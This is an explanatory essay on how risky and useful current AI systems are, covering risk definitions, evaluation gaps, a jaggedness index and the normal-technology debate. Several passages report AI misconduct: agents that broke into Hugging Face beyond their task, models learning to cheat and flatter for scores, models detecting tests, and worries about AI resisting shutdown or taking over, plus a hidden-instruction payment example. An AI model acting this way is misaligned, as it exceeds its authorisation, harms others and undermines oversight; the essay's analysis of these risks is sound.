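# How Risky and How Useful Today's AI Systems Are, and Why Their Uneven Abilities Make Forecasting Hard

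## What counts as high risk, high reward and a capability gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing, planning or programming. For most of the field's history, each system did one job, like playing chess or ranking search results. The systems now in dispute are general-purpose and take on many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, puts the number of users at almost a billion.

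Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how dangerous today's AI systems are and how much good they do. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "high risk" can mean several different things, and because the systems' abilities are so uneven that two careful users can form opposite impressions.

### Language models and agents

Most general-purpose systems rest on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text and writes new text in reply to a user. Developers feed billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. When the output is wrong, typically because the network predicted the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. This stage takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then rewards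 answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as working code. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power but helps with hard problems. Because a model's skills emerge from training rather than being written by hand, developers cannot always predict them and learn what a new model can do largely by testing it.

An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a store of notes. The software runs the model in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next. An agent may therefore act on a mistake before a person sees it, whereas a chatbot only shows its answer to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

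In December 2026, the strongest AI systems open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. Anthropic says on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and direct more than a thousand subagents, each handling part of the job. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that an Anthropic engineer gave the model an empty folder and eight days later had a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. None of the three leads in every area. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first across 206 tasks from eleven high-value fields, such as chip design and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. The newest model may also make little difference for everyday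 purposes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees no appreciable improvement over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 except on difficult, complex or long work.

### Four questions inside the word "risk"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. That already makes two questions, and arguments about AI usually involve two more:

- How likely is the harm?
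- How bad would it be?
- How much does AI add to a danger that existed without it?
- Does the claim concern today's systems, or those of the next few years?

People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether a risk is high. For example, Ruth and Omar might both believe that, with today's AI available, the chance of someone deliberately releasing a deadly pathogen in any given year is 1 in 20,000, and that the release would kill 40,000 people. The expected harm is then two deaths a year. Ruth calls this a low risk because household ladders kill more people than that, and in almost every year there would be no release. Omar calls it high because 40,000 deaths at once would overwhelm the hospitals, and he doesn't think any number of years without a release makes up for that. They disagree about whether a rare catastrophe should count for more than frequent accidents with the same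 average death toll, and better data about AI would not settle that.

Suppose that without AI the chance would have been 1 in 25,000. The expected toll would have been 1.6 deaths a year, so AI accounts for 0.4. Ruth can truthfully say that AI adds less than one death a year, and Omar can truthfully say that it has raised the danger by a quarter. This addition is called marginal risk, and its size depends heavily on the comparison. A new model may add a lot to what a person could do with a library and a search engine, yet almost nothing to what last year's model already offered. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from one model to the next can build up. If ten releases each raise a risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each increase looks acceptable by itself, but together they raise the risk by about 63 per cent.

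Researchers can measure part of this with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results, called the uplift, is an estimate of how much AI adds to a person's ability at that task. Estimating the probability of disaster from the uplift requires further assumptions about how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face.

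Timing causes at least as much confusion. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts think the most severe risks are decades away, while others expect them within a few years. A preliminary version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), attributed much of this disagreement to different expectations about how fast the technology will advance, what steps society will take and how well those steps will work. A person can therefore consistently call today's systems fairly harmless and their successors dangerous. Bengio and colleagues take roughly this position on loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On their evidence, systems at the time lacked the abilities for it but were improving in relevant ones.

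The same four questions apply to rewards. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. According to *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026), the system screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. It estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. If success earns exactly $20,000 and failure earns nothing, the plan has an expected value of $4,000 to $8,000, before subtracting whatever Mollick could have earned without AI. This is only a forecast, because Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the system could run the business. He worried that it would take customers' money and deliver something poor.

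### Threats to jobs, security and safety

Most of the argument about risk concerns three threats. AI may displace workers or lower their pay. People may misuse it to break into computers or make weapons, which is a security threat. The system itself may also err or misbehave without anyone intending harm, which is what "safety" means when people distinguish it from security.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about, and their list is close to this one. Malicious use covers scams and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as loss of control. Systemic risks arise from wide use across society, even when every system works as intended. These include job losses and damage to human autonomy, for example when people get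 used to accepting a machine's output without checking it.

The categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If a thief hides instructions in a web page and a company's agent obeys them and pays out money, the theft is both misuse and malfunction. Over-reliance is also hard to classify. Their scheme treats it as systemic because it is a habit of the user, but it does the most damage when the system has made an error.

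The review covers only "emerging" risks, which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The inclusion of a risk does not mean that it is likely or severe.

### Where the evidence runs out

The evidence behind these categories is very uneven. Harm from AI-generated media is well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

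More testing would be of limited help because results before release can differ from behaviour in actual use, a problem called the "evaluation gap". Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the questions appeared in a model's training data, its score partly reflects memory. Some benchmarks also allow shortcuts. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Even a score unaffected by these problems can fail to reflect serious harms. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

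The gap also shows up in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Outsiders also know less about AI systems than developers do, because companies keep much of their training data and internal test results private and use stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

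The 2026 review also covers only evidence published before December 2025. It listed carrying out multi-day projects independently among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, but by November 2026 Anthropic had presented the eight-day operating system. A single showcase from the developer does not establish that such projects usually succeed, but it does contradict the claim that AI cannot do them. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the review's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already given the speed of the field as their reason for updating the 2025 edition early.

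### Jaggedness and capability gaps

An AI system's scores are harder to interpret because a system that does well on one task frequently can't be relied on for similar ones, as a person often can. Jaggedness is this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. A jagged system fails at some tasks that look no harder than ones it does well. A capability gap is a kind of task at which a system falls well below the level it reaches elsewhere.

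Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, in a fun form, a notoriously hard literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable wrote a piece on each of 35 major works and annotated the poems with what Auden had published about them. Mollick found no major errors and thought the job would have taken people months. But the first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but no fun. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem in minutes after Mollick complained, but it flagged none of them unprompted. The scholarship was expert work, but Fable had a capability gap in judging whether a reader would enjoy the result. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the AI, a difference in taste or a vague request.

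Another of Mollick's projects went wrong because of a similar error of judgement. According to 新智元, a team of agents under Fable built 328 three-dimensional virtual worlds in two days. When Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, they set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

People's abilities are also uneven, so any measure of jaggedness needs a baseline. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the typical human pattern and offers a formula for the distance from it. A model counts as smooth if it has the same peaks and dips as people, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything. A very strong system can therefore be very jagged. A capability gap need not be below human level either, since a system that is world-class at mathematics but only competent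 at law has a gap in law.

A system that can't design an enjoyable website may still help an attacker find holes in software, so failure at an easy task doesn't show that a system is too limited to be dangerous. Likewise, a brilliant result in one field doesn't justify relying on the system's work in another field without checking it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, when he pointed out that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with management consultants published that September, introduced "jagged" for the irregular line between tasks AI does easily and seemingly similar ones beyond it. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the term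 "jagged intelligence" online, with the example that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems and yet get wrong which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within three minutes to point out the paper, and that Karpathy conceded he had perhaps come across the phrase before.

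AI abilities are still called "jagged", but the examples have changed. By the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks as typical failures. Writing in November, Mollick finds the jaggedness in taste and judgement, and no longer in simple errors or invented facts. By then the question had become whether Fable 5.2 amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Mollick defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Even by that narrow definition, Mollick answers "almost", and calls the result "Jagged AGI".

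## Three views of today's AI: ordinary technology, present danger, or warning of worse

People who agree with Mollick about what Fable 5.2 can do still disagree about what will follow. Some expect AI's gains and harms to arrive over decades, as electricity's did. Others consider today's systems already dangerous, for the same reason that they are valuable. A third group worries much more about future systems than today's. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

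### An ordinary technology, arriving slowly

The slow-arrival view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool rather than something like a separate species, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think governments should treat it as they treat other powerful technologies. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, incoherent. They present all this as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

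Their case rests on the delay between an ability and its effects. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this delay into stages. Researchers develop a method such as the language model, companies build products on it, early users work out what the products are good for, and finally whole organisations adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the method doesn't speed up the others. A discussion published by the technology publisher O'Reilly illustrates this with the electrification of factories. Steam-driven factories had one central power plant, and early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. The large gains came when owners rebuilt the factory around small motors at each machine, which took decades.

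Mistakes also slow adoption. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argued that agents often have to learn from failures inside real organisations, and that people are reluctant to be the test subjects. In an example from the conversation, a research agent that drafts a report was already more useful than one that shops online, because a bad draft does less harm than a purchase that wastes money.

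Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the huge number of AI users doesn't show that diffusion is fast, because a company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight and still find that few of them use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old by the standards of the field, but the thesis that AI is normal technology doesn't depend on models being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. Only evidence about use and its effects can test it, and such evidence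 takes years to collect.

They are, if anything, more impressed by the technology in their later writing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has an effect. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want people to work on making trials faster, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as the end of the discussion.

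Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, has put a number on the gains. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. It multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work:

1. AI could do or speed up about 20 per cent of US work, weighted by pay.
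2. For about 23 per cent of that work, the switch will pay for itself within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all work.
3. In experiments, AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

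*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a synthesis of 30 publications by Acemoglu and his co-authors, puts the ceiling at 0.53 to 0.66 per cent. The lower figure allows for hard tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

Even if the switch to AI paid for itself on all the exposed work, not just 23 per cent of it, the gain by this method would be only about 2.9 per cent in ten years. A much larger gain would require AI to take over much more of the economy or save far more on each task. Acemoglu accepts this, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that really big gains from automation would need "something close to AGI".

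The calculation's weak point is its inputs, which come from experiments with early chatbots that could help a person with a piece of work but could not carry out a project alone. Acemoglu's May 2026 slides, *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu 2026), still use studies from 2023, including one in which programmers worked 56 per cent faster with an AI assistant, and describe the overall results as mixed. The calculation also covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new products and faster research, where many optimists expect most of the benefit.

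Acemoglu thinks AI can cause harm even if its gains are small. He wrote *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu 2026) after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other organisations' systems. In one case OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was outside the assignment, but went ahead because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing it.

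Acemoglu calls the problem with today's AI "distorted intelligence". Developers train models to maximise scores such as user approval or tasks completed, and the models learn to cheat and flatter because that raises the score. He also suspects that each round of training for a new speciality, such as coding or law, readjusts the whole model and may unpredictably damage its other abilities, though he admits this can't be known for sure. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined fields. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and monitored models would escape human control.

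The economist Joshua Gans replied to Acemoglu point by point on Twitter. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Gans agrees that people in the labs choose a model's goals and so impose their preferences on everyone else. But he rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system can be both. AI safety researchers have long worried about that combination. Their stock example is a machine told to make paperclips that does so at the expense of everything else.

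Gans also dislikes the proposed remedy of confining AI to safe fields. It would leave experiments to a few people, and he thinks most of today's uses would never have appeared under such a rule. He would rather deal with harms as they arise, as societies do with flawed human beings. That works as long as the harms are small enough to recover from, so his optimism depends on how bad the worst accident could be.

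### One ability, both dangerous and valuable

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is an ordinary technology in its effect on jobs, but not in the dangers it poses. According to the reply by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Thompson finds the US economy about as one would expect with a normal technology, with average growth, unemployment under 5 per cent and rising employment even in jobs that looked easy to automate. He worries that dangerous abilities in hacking and biology emerge without developers planning them, and could soon appear in many other fields.

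The argument that today's AI systems are already dangerous starts from the fact that many of their abilities are dual-use, meaning equally useful for harm and for good. The clearest example is finding software flaws. Suppose a hospital's booking program never checks the length of a patient's name, so an overlong name spills into the part of memory that tells the computer what to do next. To find this flaw, a contractor hired to protect the hospital and a criminal who wants to extort it would both have to read the code, notice the missing check and construct a name that triggers the problem. The contractor would then add the missing check, while the criminal would write a name that makes the computer run a program of his own.

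An AI system that can do the work a criminal and a contractor have in common can do it for either of them. If the developer used training to remove that skill, the contractor would lose it too. The developer can have the system refuse suspicious requests, but the criminal can claim to be a contractor, and a real contractor may need a working attack to prove that a flaw matters.

It is also doubtful that a very good general problem-solver could be bad at hacking. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused a stir in April 2026, the security specialist Daniel Miessler was surprised only by the reaction. In *Mythos is Just the New Normal* (2026), he wrote that Mythos was "not even a cyber model", just one designed to solve problems well, and that people should expect a similar jump at least a couple of times a year.

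In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the dangers from AI can get worse without any breakthrough. He worries less about people attacking AI systems than about people using AI to attack everything else. He also expects AI systems to hack things by themselves, without any malice, and considers this potentially the most destabilising development. The Hugging Face break-in fits his description. OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, which is what makes an agent useful, and they found one that no one had authorised.

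Slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse and may even make matters worse. A hospital has to find money, train staff and get legal approval before it can benefit from AI, while a criminal can start using it right away. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip organisational adoption, so they base their case about misuse on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability.

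Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can come out ahead, and history offers some support. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input until it crashes, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge damage along the way, such as when 15-year-olds brought down leading websites in the early years of the internet. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger. This is more cautious than Narayanan's remark to Cotra in 2025 that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place".

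The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer only reports a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an attack or a repair. An AI agent may be able to do that work too, which helps both attackers and defenders. But defenders must also get every affected user to install the repair, and that still depends on how quickly organisations act. If AI mostly speeds up discovery, the advantage may go to whoever acts on a discovery first, and organisations with few IT staff, such as some hospitals, rarely do.

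One response to the danger of misuse is to restrict who gets the strongest models. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this can work for long. Nuclear controls can restrict a physical material, enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 compromised the Firefox browser in November, a sign of how far the skill had spread. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They suggest rewards for people who report flaws in hospital or power-grid software, and AI-assisted security tests for institutions that can't afford their own. They admit that governments have done little of this so far. A few months' delay could help a lot,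 but only if defenders used it to fix flaws.

The same reasoning applies to biology, with some differences. Knowledge that helps a researcher understand a virus could help someone spread one, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defence is also harder than in software, because no one can update people's immune systems the way they update programs. Narayanan told Cotra that the world is badly prepared for pandemics even without AI.

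### Low risk now, a warning about later

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views and became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with it. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

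Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, but called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it and was not clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger rates today's risk as low but gives a 10 per cent chance of human extinction over ten years. Spread evenly, that would be about 1 per cent a year, which hardly anyone would call low. He must therefore expect most of the risk to come from systems that do not exist yet. He thinks these could arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research.

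The idea goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who argued about 60 years ago that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Helen Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, found early signs of this. Google had used its language models in a system that found better algorithms, one of which made training a Gemini model 1 per cent faster. In November 2026, Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reported a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace. The two figures measure different things, but the second suggests a much larger effect. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

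Faster progress would be good news if people could be sure what the resulting systems would aim at. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, doubts that they can. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) reports his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could wipe out humanity within ten years. A system could develop such a goal without anyone programming it, because being switched off would stop it from finishing almost any task. People may be unable to switch off a system much more capable than they are.

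Toner's reasons for doubting that AI will remain a tool support this worry. No one understands a model part by part, as engineers understand a smartphone, and some models notice when they are being tested. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that do long tasks with little supervision. Toner stresses that the tool view is a reasonable starting point and that nearly all AI systems worked as tools when she spoke, a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

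Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written long essays on both the promise and the danger of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, argues that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as an example of the belief that AI will overcome every obstacle. The essay does discuss obstacles, such as slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions, but Amodei expects a sufficiently intelligent system to get around many of them in time.

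Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* considers the risks that AI systems turn against their makers, that individuals use AI to kill on a large scale, that governments or companies use it to seize power, and that it severely disrupts the economy. *Existential Risk*, a newsletter piece on the essay, explains the title by comparing humanity, whose power has outgrown its judgement, to a teenager with a sports car. Amodei keeps building the technology despite these risks, but by autumn 2026 he had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower, more careful pace.

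Self-interest may explain some of these warnings. An executive whose company is about to sell shares may gain if people believe its product is momentous, and Acemoglu cautions that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of most people. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who resigned, or Bengio, who has spent his career at a university. Still, it is easier to show that they are sincere than that their estimates are right. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to calculate from, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement by someone with unusually good access to the evidence.

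Some people who share his worry think the danger is already present. Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training language models on human preferences, told an interviewer in November that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, according to Way Into AI. If he is right, the claim that today's systems are low-risk holds for only a few months.

### Whether the gaps will close

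The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people can. In his view, some jobs will remain for people unless it does. He expects the gaps in AI's abilities to close as developers pay enough people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings.

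Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, think AI's performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on tasks where a computer can verify the answer, which has improved fast. When they had leading agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan adds that jobs change as AI improves. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so overcoming one of AI's weaknesses need not eliminate the job.

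Cotra and Narayanan agreed in 2025 that if models trained mostly on games and code turned out to be good at messy real-world work, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Fable's eight-day operating system is remarkable, but it does not meet this test because it is software, and an agent can check for itself whether a computer starts.

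### Whether peaks of ability matter before the gaps close

AI might transform some areas while remaining poor at ordinary jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He still expects superintelligence by 2030. These beliefs are compatible if AI is good at AI research, because it could then help build better AI that closes the remaining gaps.

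Cotra fears something similar, with companies using AI almost entirely for their own research, so that the outside world notices little for several years and then has to deal with very capable systems all at once. Narayanan predicts that the effects on everyone else will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. In the *Guide*, he and Kapoor explain that an AI can't remove the external obstacles to its use by improving its own design.

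Narayanan uses the consequences of errors to explain why agents succeed in some products and fail in others. The same reasoning suggests that people who suffer little from their errors, such as some criminals, will be able to use unreliable agents first. An accountant who gets one return in ten wrong will soon have no clients, but a hacker who fails at 99 hospitals can still profit from breaking into the hundredth.

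Narayanan has said he would change his mind if the advantage in cyberattacks moved towards attackers as models improved. He would then accept that there may be a level of ability at which to slow AI development. He regrets that nobody regularly measures which side has the advantage. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest between automated attackers and defenders that ended in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it.

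### Whether past diffusion is a guide

Narayanan and Kapoor base the ordinary-technology view on history, but they admit that AI differs from earlier technologies in one respect. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had usually waited years for the price to fall, and had practised on one at work or at a friend's house. New AI abilities reach everyone on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because only one of several slow steps, the wait for access, has disappeared.

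Critics of the ordinary-technology view can accept its historical examples and still doubt its conclusion. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI agent could do some of the adapting itself, for instance by rewriting a firm's old software to work with new systems. Adoption would then speed up as AI improved, which never happened with electricity. The history of how firms adopt technology also has little bearing on criminals, or on an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones.

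In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), Narayanan considers the ordinary-technology framework correct unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity with the past, though he doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. In the *Guide*, he and Kapoor had already acknowledged that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

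Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine looking inside the AI companies and finding that they already trusted AI to lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He answered that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also strongly supported giving outsiders that kind of access, which he said would restrict companies far less than a ban on open models.

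## How uneven today's systems are

Outsiders now have a little of the inside access that Narayanan asked for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish research work without human help, and the rates differ sharply by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

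That difference may not be jaggedness, since people might also find serving code much harder than watching a training run. Human scores on the same tasks would show whether they do.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to make the comparison. Morris and colleagues turn a set of test scores into a single number, the jaggedness index J, in four steps:

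1. Choose a set of tasks. For each one, find the average human score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average.
2. Take the model's score, x, and calculate z = (x − μ) / σ. A z of +1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, which puts it ahead of about 84 per cent of people if their scores follow a bell curve.
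3. Clip the extremes. With a limit of 3, for example, any z above +3 becomes +3 and any z below −3 becomes −3. Without this step, one vastly superhuman result could swamp all the others.
4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. With N tasks and a mean z-score of m, J = √[((z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N].

The worked example has two tasks. The first is AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students. The average score is 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = +1.99. The second task is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. People average 64.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41 per cent, so its z is −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each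 is about 1.50 from that mean, so J is 1.50.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the next generation, did better at both tasks, but it improved far more at the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. Its scores are therefore closer together, and J fell by about 0.6, which suggests that Gemini's abilities became more even as they improved.

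### Why two tasks prove little

Morris and colleagues make clear that the example only illustrates the method. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, so a different pair of tests could give almost any answer. Adding one test can also reverse the trend. If both models were two standard deviations below people at some third task, J would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, and the upgrade would have made Gemini slightly more jagged.

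Tests also have a maximum score, which limits how high a peak can look. A perfect score gives a z of only 2.50 on the mathematics exam and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that got everything right on both would still have a J of 0.47, even though it showed no weakness on either.

The choice of people for the baseline matters just as much. The mathematics average comes from students good enough to sit an invitational exam, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary sample. If the mathematics baseline were also typical adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 on that task, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. A profile that mixes the two kinds of baseline is therefore hard to interpret. Morris and colleagues suggest experts as the baseline where a skill affects safety or the economy. That makes sense for judging whether a model could replace a professional programmer,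 but typical adults are a better guide to which failures will surprise ordinary users.

There is no neutral way to pick the tasks either. Morris and colleagues consider three sources for the list. The first is the ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that psychologists use to describe human thinking. That is a manageable number, but nobody has established that a model's score on "memory" predicts how well it does a job. The second is practical skills, which are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them, and any short selection is partly arbitrary. The third is what people actually use AI for. Such a list always lags behind the technology, and it would tend to leave out tasks that AI does so badly that people have stopped asking.

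Commercial benchmarks involve the same choice. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the test on which GPT-6.2 Astra later came first. They picked fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored only 12 per cent, but because of those omissions the score is weak evidence about whether AI can help run a town hall.

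### People are uneven too

One objection is that jaggedness is normal in people too. A brilliant mathematician may write unreadable letters, for example. Morris and colleagues agree that no single person is equally good at everything, so they compare models with averages over many people and call a model jagged only if its pattern of abilities differs from the human one.

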